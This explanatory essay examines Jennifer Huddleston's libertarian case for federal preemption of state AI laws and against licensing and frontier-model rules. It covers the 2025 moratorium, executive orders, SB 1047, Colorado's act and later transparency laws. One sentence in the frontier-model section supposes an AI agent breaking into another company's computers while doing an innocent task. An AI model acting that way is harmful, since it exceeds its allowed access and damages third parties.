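# Jennifer Huddleston's libertarian case against state AI laws and licensing

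## Who is Jennifer Huddleston, and what does she mean by a light-touch approach to AI?

Jennifer Huddleston is an American lawyer and policy analyst, and a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. She writes about artificial intelligence, data privacy, antitrust and online speech, and has testified before Congress and state legislatures. She argues that Congress should override most state laws aimed at AI, that governments should not make developers obtain a licence for their models, and that existing law can deal with most of the harm people do with AI. She calls her general policy a "light-touch approach", in which governments let a technology develop without prior approval and act only against specific harms that existing law does not cover.

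Lawmakers have been moving away from a light-touch approach. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, reports in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that by February 2026 members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills on AI and state legislators about 1,200. Congress has passed no general AI law, so most of the new rules come from the states. Huddleston thinks Congress should take the lead instead.

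### Career

Huddleston studied political science at Wellesley College and law at the University of Alabama, according to her Cato Institute biography. Before law school, according to her Mercatus Center biography, she taught in the Mississippi Delta and worked for the Charles Koch Foundation, the industrialist's grant-making body. She became a research fellow at Mercatus, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, where her listed work starts around 2018. By March 2020 she was director of technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute. The American Action Forum (2021) advertised that post in September 2021, so she probably left around then. She then became policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. She was a research fellow at Cato by July 2023 and still held that title in March 2024.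 The Cato Podcast (2025) introduced her as a senior fellow in August 2025.

NetChoice is a trade association that lobbies openly. Its *2021 In Review* (2022) counts 37 members and repeats Politico's description of the group as "tech's most aggressive lobbying presence in DC". Google, Meta and Amazon have been among the members. Cato, which Charles Koch helped to found in the 1970s, relies on private donations. Readers may fairly want to know about these ties, but they do not settle whether her arguments are right. Her arguments also do not appear to have come from NetChoice. The Mercatus Center argues that governments should generally permit experiments with new technology by default, which is close to her own view, and she was filing comments on federal AI guidance in March 2020, before she joined NetChoice.

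### How Congress and the states share the power to regulate

The US Constitution gives Congress specific powers, including the power to regulate commerce between the states. The Tenth Amendment leaves powers not given to the federal government to the states or the people. In practice, federal and state authority overlap a great deal. A state can write its own rules on fraud, insurance, hiring or product safety, and those rules bind companies that do business with its residents, wherever their offices are. Congress can also regulate that business because it crosses state lines.

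When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a principle known as federal preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating some matter. A court can also find state law preempted because it clashes with a federal law or enters a field that federal law already fills. If Congress has not legislated on a matter, states are mostly free to act, although courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily.

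A working example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, Huddleston (2025) told the Justice Department that Section 230 already overrides inconsistent state laws on how platforms moderate content. No such statute exists for AI, and she suggested that Congress use its commerce power to create one. A moratorium on state AI laws had come before Congress earlier that year. In response to the same request, the privacy group EPIC (2025) published a letter in which state legislators and civil society organisations called the states "the primary regulatory actors" in the American system. Both sides appeal to federalism, but they disagree about whether AI is the kind of business the commerce power is meant to cover.

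Huddleston's version of preemption would leave states some authority over AI. In a 2023 article for the Cato Institute, she offered home-sharing as a model. Some American states have stopped their cities from banning services such as Airbnb but let them keep their ordinances on noise and rubbish. By analogy, a state could not ban or broadly regulate AI but could still decide how its own agencies use it.

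### The argument, step by step

Huddleston explains her reasoning most fully in *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy* (Huddleston 2023), which she filed in June 2023 with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department office that advises the president on internet policy. She starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity or the internet. Much of it is old and unremarkable. Her examples in that filing and in her House testimony the following year, *White House Overreach on AI* (Huddleston 2024), include credit-card fraud detection, traffic directions, customer-service chatbots and the software that completes a half-typed sentence. This makes AI hard to define in law. If "AI" means any machine that does a task requiring human intelligence, a statute on AI covers many ordinary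 algorithms.

Her second premise is that "not all uses can be predicted," as she told the House subcommittee. A government that tried to foresee them all, she argued, would stifle the ones nobody had yet thought of. She made the point again in June 2026 in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (Huddleston 2026), comparing a lawmaker who presumes to know where AI is heading now with one who presumed to know in 1996 where the internet was heading.

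She concludes from these two premises that a rule for the technology as a whole will burden harmless uses as well as harmful ones, including uses that don't exist yet and so have no advocates. The rule may also be out of date by the time it takes effect, which she and others call the pacing problem. She therefore argues that people should be free to build AI by default.

That default is usually called permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and release new products without first asking a regulator. The opposite is the precautionary approach, which restricts a product until someone has shown it to be safe. Adam Thierer, an R Street Institute analyst whose work Huddleston cites, writes in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) that precaution treats new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent, whereas permissionless innovation presumes them innocent. Huddleston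 drew much the same distinction in an interview with the news site PYMNTS (2023), contrasting Europe, where innovators need permission of a sort before they start, with an American "permissionless approach" in which they offer their products and the market decides.

There is a good deal of middle ground between the two poles. On the same day as Huddleston's 2023 filing, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2023), a group of scholars and practitioners, sent the same office its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)*. The group wrote that designers and deployers of AI "must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective", which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a precautionary rule would. But it asked for repeated checks over a product's life, and a duty to test or report is different from a duty to wait for approval.

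Huddleston tends to see such duties as precautionary. In her 2024 testimony, she described President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a shift towards a "precautionary and permissioned" approach. Her main example was the order's use of the Defense Production Act, a law for national security emergencies, to make developers of high-risk models notify the government and undergo safety testing. The order did not make any company wait for approval before releasing a model, so "permissioned" overstated what it required. Her other complaint, that the president was regulating while Congress was still deciding what to do, does not depend on that label.

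Huddleston treats freedom to build as the default and would deal with harm first through existing law. In 2023 she compared AI to a hammer, which can do damage but isn't banned; people are instead held responsible for the harm they do with it. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and anti-discrimination law already governs lending, education and hiring. She cited Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had said that lenders do not escape their legal duties by letting an opaque model decide. If a statute does not cover decisions made with algorithms, she thinks legislators should clarify it. She also thinks they should look for old rules that block useful AI in medicine or finance.

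Where the harm is less clear, she prefers soft law, meaning voluntary standards and best practices that companies, officials and interest groups work out together. She suggests this approach for algorithmic bias and for the tension between privacy and the need for large data sets. Such groups can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, and they may conclude that a binding law is necessary or that an old one should be repealed. But a company can ignore a voluntary standard. Wheeler shares her worry that lawmakers define the future by what they know today, but he still wants binding rules, because without them companies act "unilaterally in their own interest". Huddleston relies on consumers, social norms and the threat of existing law to restrain companies.

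Huddleston puts new legislation last, for specific harms that remain. In a 2023 article for Cato, she added that governments should in the meantime teach people how AI works and limit the state's own use of it, above all in law enforcement. In June 2026 she wrote that the principles in that article still held, and named cybersecurity and government use as areas that may need particular rules.

People can call for a "light touch" without supporting this programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) contrasts a light touch with laissez-faire, and opens with Anthropic's decision not to make its Mythos model generally available because of the model's hacking abilities.

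### A worked example: labels for AI products

On 12 September 2023, a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection held a hearing on transparency in AI (U.S. Senate, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Huddleston submitted a written statement for it. One idea under discussion at the time was a duty to tell consumers whenever a product uses AI, which sounds like a very mild form of regulation.

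Huddleston objected that the definitions in most proposals covered far more than ChatGPT, so search engines, spellcheckers and phone voice assistants would all need a notice even though the products had not changed. Their makers would have to pay to comply. Consumers would soon see the same notice on nearly everything, stop reading it, and learn nothing they could act on. She added that government "should not be in the business of being a user interface designer", since the best way to inform people differs from product to product.

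She offers no study of label fatigue, though experience with cookie banners makes it plausible. The argument is good against a broad definition of AI but much weaker against a narrow one. Hickenlooper (2023), the senator who chaired the hearing, offered a narrower definition in his opening statement, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, where he distinguished "Narrow-AI" such as Alexa and Siri from generative systems that plan trips and make artwork. A law that required labels only on realistic synthetic video, for example, would exempt spellcheck and give viewers useful information. Huddleston could still object to the government dictating the label's design, but the fatigue argument would mostly no longer apply.

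In the same statement, she made the main exception to her rule, writing that policymakers should aim regulation at specific harms or applications "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". Her filing three months earlier had a slightly different test, "catastrophic, irreversible, irreparable risks that are likely to occur", and listed it beside ordinary laws that give redress for particular harms. The September statement also ends by allowing tailored measures against "otherwise unaddressed harms". So she accepts some regulation, and the catastrophe test is best read as a way to restrict an application before it has hurt anyone.

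The bar is still high because it depends on probability. Suppose an AI system had a one-in-fifty chance of enabling an attack that would kill a million people. The expected toll would be 20,000 lives, but nobody would call the attack highly likely, so on a literal reading the exception would not apply. Her second premise raises the bar further. If nobody can predict the uses of AI, it is hard to show in advance that a given use is highly likely to end in catastrophe, so the uncertainty that counts against broad rules also counts against precaution. She also thinks the worst warnings are unsound, as the title *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) shows.

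### Did a light touch build the American internet?

Huddleston also appeals to history. In a 2023 article, she wrote that American policymakers in the 1990s presumed the internet would be free unless someone proved a regulation necessary. She called this "critical" to the country's success and said Europe had burdened its entrepreneurs with red tape. By June 2026 she was calling the approach "part of" what allowed American companies to lead the world, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

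Some of the support for this claim comes from people who want more regulation. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, grant that Section 230 is widely credited with making the modern internet possible. A site that carries millions of strangers' posts could hardly survive if it had to answer in court for each of them. Huddleston's more recent evidence is that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, kept companies from launching some AI products in Europe early on. That is a real drawback, but a delayed launch in the 2020s is weak evidence about who led the internet industry in the 1990s.

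But the United States also differed from Europe in many other ways. It had far more venture capital and a national market of more than 250 million people, most of whom shared a language, while a European start-up met a new language and legal system at each border. The federal government also spent heavily on research. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and the National Science Foundation funded the network that carried much of the internet's early traffic. On liability, the two sides were closer than Huddleston's contrast implies, since Europe, as Schonander and MacCarthy note, "soon followed suit" with a shield of its own. If both had the shield, it cannot explain the gap between them. Huddleston does not try to separate these causes. Light regulation probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much. The size of the American market does give her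 some support on a different point, because a single national market depends partly on a single set of rules.

A lack of rules doesn't always help innovators either. Fortune (2020) reported that NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, was trying to have AI take over some of its controllers' work. The project leader's biggest obstacle was the lack of safety regulations for AI in aviation. Huddleston accepts a version of this point, since she wants soft law partly to give companies certainty, but a voluntary code would probably not be enough for an airline or its insurers.

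Other critics accept that the policy worked but object to its side effects. Schonander and MacCarthy argue that the immunity that let platforms grow also let them become sources of disinformation, hate speech, political extremism and risks to children's mental health. They describe Section 230 as an exemption from "normal legal liability", which points to a problem with using the internet, Huddleston's preferred precedent, as a model for AI. Her case for leaving AI alone relies on existing law to address harms, but Congress had exempted internet platforms from part of that law.

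## Why does she want Congress rather than the states to set AI rules?

Huddleston's case for Congress begins with the view that a national market should have national rules. A company that puts an AI product online can reach customers in every state on the same day. She made this case on 12 September 2025 in comments to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council, a White House advisory body, and again late that year in a Cato Institute post on preemption that appears to be hers. The post's writer refers back to a June discussion of the same subject, and Huddleston published one that month.

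### The argument from interstate commerce

In her comments, Huddleston calls AI and the internet "interstate and even international" by nature. The late-2025 post adds that computing power, model development and other main components of AI cross state borders, so a state law on any of them has effects well outside the state.

This is a good argument that Congress may regulate AI, but a weaker one that states should not. Insurers and banks also sell nationwide, and states regulate both. The Washington Examiner's *Should federal privacy legislation preempt state law?* uses the example of wood pellets to argue that if the wood products industry can comply with differing state laws, technology companies can too.

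Huddleston therefore needs to show that a state's AI rules affect the rest of the country more than its other rules do. Her best example is regulation of the models themselves, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If one state sets a strict rule for models, the developer can follow it everywhere, build a separate version for that state, or stay out of the American market. She warns that some products might be unavailable "anywhere in the United States". The Mercatus Center's *When States Get It Wrong and the Case for Federal Preemption*, from around 2018, describes a milder outcome, in which the most restrictive state becomes the national regulator by default because companies want one set of standards for all their users.

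In that milder outcome, though, every company builds to California's rules, so it faces one rulebook rather than a real patchwork. The complaint is then that Californians wrote the rules for everyone else. Fifty rulebooks become expensive when they require different things, so that a company can follow the strictest state's rules and still break another's. Huddleston says that state privacy laws conflict "at times", but she doesn't name two state AI laws in either text that a company could not obey together.

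One of her examples involves laws that are friendly to AI. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules so that a company can try out a product under supervision. Suppose one state admits a start-up whose software assesses insurance claims to its sandbox. The waiver covers only that state. To sell nationwide, the start-up must apply 49 more times, to regulators with their own forms, timetables and conditions, unless the states agree to recognise one another's approvals. These applications can add up to a burden even if every state is welcoming, and a company with a large legal department will bear it more easily than one with ten employees.

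It is less clear that preemption would help this start-up. A sandbox offers relief from existing rules, in this case state insurance law, which applies with or without AI. Huddleston would leave generally applicable law in place, so the company would still need relief from each state. Mutual recognition of sandboxes between states would solve the problem more directly. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) has proposed a similar approach to privacy, in which a federal statute would make states honour contracts where a company and its customers choose one state's privacy law. A company could then follow one state's rules while states continued to compete to write good ones. The risk is that companies would all choose the weakest rules. Huddleston mentions the lack of reciprocity between sandboxes but does not discuss reciprocity as an alternative to preemption.

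### What would a patchwork cost?

Huddleston argues that small companies suffer most, and the logic is sound. A lawyer charges about the same to read a statute whether the client has ten employees or ten thousand. If each state's law cost $20,000 to comply with, all fifty would cost $1 million, which could bankrupt a new company but would barely affect Google. Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small firms, but each firm still has to find out whether it qualifies.

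She also cites two large figures, both about data privacy. She writes that the "current patchwork" of privacy laws will cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032. Her source is a January 2022 study by Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Only three states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by then, so the study had to forecast the cost of laws that did not yet exist. ITIF itself argues for federal preemption in its *Comments to the US Justice Department Regarding State Laws* (2025), which respond to the same request she answered.

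The other figure, which she takes from an October 2019 CNBC report, is $55 billion, California's own estimate of what companies would initially spend to comply with its privacy law. That is the cost of complying with one state's law, not the cost of differences between state laws. Companies would have paid much of it under an identical federal statute.

Neither number transfers easily to AI, because a privacy law can affect almost any business with a website and a customer list, while a law on frontier models affects a handful of developers. Huddleston gives no estimate for AI, but she says Colorado delayed its AI law partly because of the cost. The delay is some evidence that the law was expensive, but it also shows a state changing course without Congress.

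The late-2025 post counts over 1,000 state bills and more than 160 enacted laws. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports over 800 more bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 2026. But most bills die, and some of the 160 laws merely commission studies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes the Trump administration's claim that fifty states are heading in fifty directions, and argues that state policies reveal what Americans want. Huddleston does not answer that objection directly, though the sandbox example suggests she might say that fifty similar laws still mean fifty regulators. But similar laws are cheaper to comply with than conflicting ones, so she needs to specify which kind the states are passing to support her cost argument.

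### What Congress would decide and what states would keep

A federal law can set a floor and let states require more, as the federal minimum wage does, or it can set a ceiling and forbid them to. Huddleston says a federal privacy law should be "a ceiling not a floor", and criticises a 2022 privacy bill that would have blocked new state laws but left many existing ones alone. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a federal floor would let states keep adding their own requirements.

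She wants Congress to give any agency a narrow task with clear instructions, rather than replace fifty state regulators with one powerful federal regulator. The Transportation Department can deal with self-driving cars, for instance, but should not claim authority over chatbots just because they give advice on traffic. Her model is the federal law on children's online privacy, which gives the Federal Trade Commission specific powers to prevent a specific harm.

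States would keep control of their own use of AI, including procurement, police use and the data they collect. They could reform energy policy, which affects AI only incidentally. They could still enforce generally applicable laws against fraud and discrimination, and could amend them to clarify that using AI does not excuse a violation.

Many ordinary business uses of AI fall between these lists. Suppose an Ohio employer rejects Ohio applicants using software that is made in California and sold nationwide. Huddleston would let Ohio apply its discrimination law, but it is less clear whether she would let the state require an audit before anyone used the software. State laws on AI in hiring are among those that worry her. The interstate commerce argument works well for laws on how developers build models, but much less well for laws on how a local employer or landlord uses them.

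Supporters of state laws also say that states learn by experiment. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives voice-cloning laws as an example. Huddleston accepts the phrase "laboratories of democracy" but replies that a state's experiment can impose large costs on people elsewhere. That is a fair answer for model-level regulation. But her own premise that nobody can predict the uses of AI supports state experiments. If nobody knows which rule will work, we should learn more from fifty attempts than from one, and a mistake by Ohio does less damage than a mistake by Congress. Huddleston can reply that the same ignorance is a reason to have no new rule at all, but that is an argument for less regulation rather than for federal regulation.

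### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (O'Donoghue, 2025) reported that the moratorium barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an R Street Institute explainer that Huddleston cites, says that one exception let a state impose a requirement on AI if it treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. A general ban on deceptive advertising would therefore survive, but a law requiring bias audits only for hiring algorithms would not.

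Budget packages of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions that have too little to do with the budget. The Senate version therefore made federal broadband funding depend on the moratorium. States that kept regulating AI would lose access to the money, as an opinion article for Fox News explained in opposing the plan. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for matters such as child safety, but Blackburn soon abandoned it because she wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked the states. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which left states free to keep regulating AI (Kohler, 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*).

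Huddleston defended the moratorium on 12 June in a Cato post, *Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation*. She defended it again in her September comments, two months after nearly every senator had voted against it. She argued that a moratorium gives Congress time to debate AI policy without a costly patchwork of state laws developing in the meantime, and that it leaves generally applicable law in force.

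But Congress might do nothing with the time. The House text contained no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a substantive federal rule. In Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier add that a ban would leave state representatives unable to act for citizens, while technology companies could still tell Washington what they want.

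Huddleston answers people who want states to "fill the void" by arguing that the void is smaller than they think, because fraud and discrimination are already illegal and most of the remaining questions are interstate ones that belong to Congress. This is persuasive for harms like fraud committed with a chatbot, but it leaves open who would deal with a harm that no existing law covers if Congress stayed deadlocked for ten years. She writes of federal rules only "if regulation is necessary", so she might see a Congress that passed nothing as keeping to the light-touch approach, while Sanders and Schneier would see it as having failed.

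The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025) offers a warning from the mortgage market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a federal bank regulator stopped states from enforcing consumer protection laws against national banks. Predatory lending spread, and Congress later limited the regulator's power to override state law. The comparison is only partly fair to Huddleston, who would let states keep enforcing general consumer law against AI companies, but it shows what can happen when the federal government removes state enforcers and its own regulator is lax.

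The moratorium also had a constitutional problem, because the Tenth Amendment prevents Congress from giving orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because it commanded the states without regulating any private person. An analysis in Just Security argues that the moratorium had the same defect, and that Congress would instead have to regulate private conduct itself or give companies an explicit right to engage in it. Huddleston does not address this in the September comments or the preemption post.

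Huddleston offers two precedents from the early internet, Section 230 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The 1998 law stopped states from placing new taxes on internet access, at first for three years. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, cites it too, along with federal preemption in aviation and railways. These laws show that Congress can act early and that its decision can last. But the two internet laws are better precedents for a narrow statute than for the moratorium, a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI law. Each protected companies from a specific tax or type of lawsuit and left most other state law on internet business alone.

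### Trump's executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again on 20 November 2025, when congressional Republicans made a last-minute attempt to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). Congress declined to include it. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes the executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December as continuing the effort behind the two failed bills.

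The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened some states' federal funding. It also gave the FTC an unusual job, based on the theory that state laws against algorithmic discrimination force developers to alter "truthful outputs" (ZwillGen, 2025). Under this theory, a developer that adjusts a model to satisfy such a law is deceiving its customers, so the federal ban on deception overrides the state law.

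Huddleston had commented on a leaked draft while the signing still looked unlikely. She thought parts of it were harmless, since the Justice Department could already sue states. But she thought the funding condition looked like legislation by executive order, which she said "raises concerns regardless of the administration". She objected to the FTC provision on free speech grounds, arguing that a federal agency that decides what counts as true is worrying, as is a state law that shapes what a model may say. This is one of her better arguments, and it goes against her own side. If the FTC could declare that adjusting a model for bias makes it untruthful, the FTC under a later administration could declare the opposite.

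She also prefers a statute because it lasts, while a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Trump's order also changes little unless courts rule against the states. After the signing, a Cato Institute post, also apparently hers, called the order "a positive step" but repeated that it was revocable and that the FTC provision raised concerns. She had objected to Biden's 2023 order partly because the president was regulating before Congress had decided. She still objected to the method under Trump, but she judged his order less harshly because, she said, it was aimed at state regulation and not at the technology.

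The post also welcomed the order's use of the Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate trade. Huddleston and Ian Adams argued in 2019 that state privacy laws might breach that limit. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* notes that this Commerce Clause doctrine mainly concerns discrimination against out-of-state businesses, while state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* also finds that the order conflicts with how the doctrine has developed. The Justice Department created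 its task force on 9 January 2026, but the task force had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts published *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, was not alone on the right. Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union, agrees that the patchwork is hard for national developers to navigate but says the administration's response "goes well beyond the problem". Conservatives who want Washington to do less have reason to dislike any law that moves power there. Huddleston replies that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so a federal rule for a national market respects federalism as long as states keep control of truly local matters. That answers people who think preemption is always illegitimate, but Nabil objected to the breadth of the response, and on that Huddleston says only that the details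 matter.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the 2026 elections

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would block state laws on AI development for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce generally applicable laws. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency duties, reports of critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent verification organisations. Because the draft would regulate companies directly, it would largely avoid the Tenth Amendment objection.

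Five days later Huddleston called the draft "an important moment", whatever its specifics, because it meant Congress had recognised that neither a state patchwork nor a series of impermanent executive orders was the right approach. She did not judge the specifics, saying Cato's scholars would analyse them. The Cato Institute later published an unsigned primer on the draft, which supported the split between development and use but questioned whether it would hold, since companies may adopt one state's rules on use as a national standard. That assessment can't be attributed to Huddleston, although she shares the worry about spillover.

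The draft makes Huddleston choose between two of her goals, a single national standard and narrow rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) argued that preemption would require bipartisan compromise, and in this draft Republicans would get preemption in exchange for federal duties on developers. Huddleston's arguments about cost favour that exchange, since complying with one set of duties is cheaper than complying with fifty. Her arguments against broad rules count against it, particularly if the federal duties are stricter than most states would have chosen.

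Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so Huddleston would probably have to accept more federal regulation in exchange for preemption of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, her colleague Londoño (2026) expects the new Congress to favor heavy-handed regulation, tempered by the need to survive a presidential veto. Outside Congress, the two sides of the preemption debate have hardly moved. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 2 December debate on the issue between EPIC's head, Alan Butler, a Utah lawmaker and a technology industry representative.

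Huddleston does not appear to have published anything on preemption since the vote. The Mercatus article from around 2018 recommends preemption only when leaving an issue to the states creates "more problems than mere inefficiency", and warns that it is hard to preempt state law without enlarging the federal government. By that standard, a strict federal AI law could be worse than the patchwork of state laws it replaced.

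## Why does she oppose frontier-model laws and government licences?

How strongly Huddleston objects to an AI law depends mainly on what it regulates. Use-level rules cover what people do with AI, such as rejecting job applicants, while model-level rules cover how a developer builds or releases a model, before anyone uses it. The same model can draft letters, screen applicants and help a criminal write phishing emails. Huddleston would punish the criminal rather than regulate the model.

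In the late-2025 Cato Institute post that appears to be hers, the writer calls state laws on models "particularly problematic". She objects that such laws could lead developers to withdraw products nationwide and that they place "static requirements" on a technology that is changing quickly.

Some people outside the libertarian camp accept part of Huddleston's argument. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the case for federal regulation is strongest in model development, because it is a national industry and the federal government is building expertise in it. But Carnegie therefore wants Congress to write rules on national security and transparency, while Huddleston doubts that most such rules are needed. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models.

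Huddleston's focus on bad actors leaves out the damage a model can do without anyone intending it. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while carrying out an innocent task, its user has arguably done nothing wrong, and the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible.

### California's SB 1047

The best-known proposed state law on frontier models was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The dangers Wiener had in mind included chemical, nuclear or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure,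 according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The bill did not require the state's approval before release, so it was not a licensing regime.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, and he asked for a future bill aimed at AI that is used in high-risk settings or involves critical decisions or sensitive data. He also warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

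Newsom's first reason resembles Huddleston's distinction between models and uses, but she does not appear to have published a critique of SB 1047. Her 2025 comments cite the bill only in a footnote, as one of several state measures on AI models.

Her general objection to static rules applies to the bill's threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations in 2024, an equally capable model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the law would not cover it. Carnegie reports that critics made this argument and added that the threshold might also come to cover routine models. The final bill partly addressed these criticisms by letting a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but it did not let the agency reset the $100 million threshold.

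### Colorado, Texas and New York

Huddleston's main example of a harmful model law is Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, sponsored by state senator Robert Rodriguez (Colorado Politics, 2025). As passed in 2024, the act covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important. Developers of these systems, and the companies that use them, must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

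Colorado's law is an odd example of model-level regulation, because it covers systems based on what people use them for. It is close to what Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047. Huddleston still has some grounds for the label. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* argues that a rule on use works as a rule on models when complying with it requires developers to change how they build a system. Colorado puts duties on developers directly, so a company selling hiring software might well redesign it for every customer. But if a rule on use can have this effect, the distinction between models and uses is too unclear to settle which laws states should be allowed to pass.

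Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law from February to June 2026. In November 2025, PYMNTS's *Colorado AI Law in the Spotlight* reported that the state was looking to "rewind the tape" on the law. A few weeks later, President Trump's executive order on state AI laws singled it out. In September 2025, Carnegie had found that other states had declined to copy Colorado and that the few considering rules for developers mostly wanted transparency.

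Her other two examples are weaker. Texas's HB 149 bans people from developing AI for certain purposes. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* discusses its bans on systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct and systems intended to produce illegal deepfakes. A company with no such purpose has little to fear from these bans and seems unlikely to leave the American market over them. The newsletter adds that the draft Great American AI Act would leave this kind of state law in place.

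Huddleston cites New York bill S 1169, whose title her footnote gives as an act to establish an AI task force. If that title is right, the bill would not regulate models. New York's law on frontier developers is a different measure, the RAISE Act, which would have suited her argument much better. Of the four measures she names, only SB 1047 is clearly about frontier models, and it never took effect.

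### Do frontier laws hurt small companies?

States have since enacted milder laws than SB 1047. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest, with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois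 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Huddleston argues in her comments that frontier-model laws, like privacy laws, would raise costs for small businesses in particular. This objection does not fit these laws well, because their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the revenue test appears only in the definition of a "large frontier developer", so a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has some duties, but a company that can afford to train such a model is not a small business in the ordinary sense.

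A defender of her argument could point out that compliance costs also reach small companies indirectly, because thousands of them build products on the large developers' models, but the amounts are probably small. If a developer had annual revenue of $500 million and spent $10 million a year on compliance, passing on the whole cost would raise its prices by about 2 per cent. A start-up that spent $50,000 a year on access to the model would pay another $1,000.

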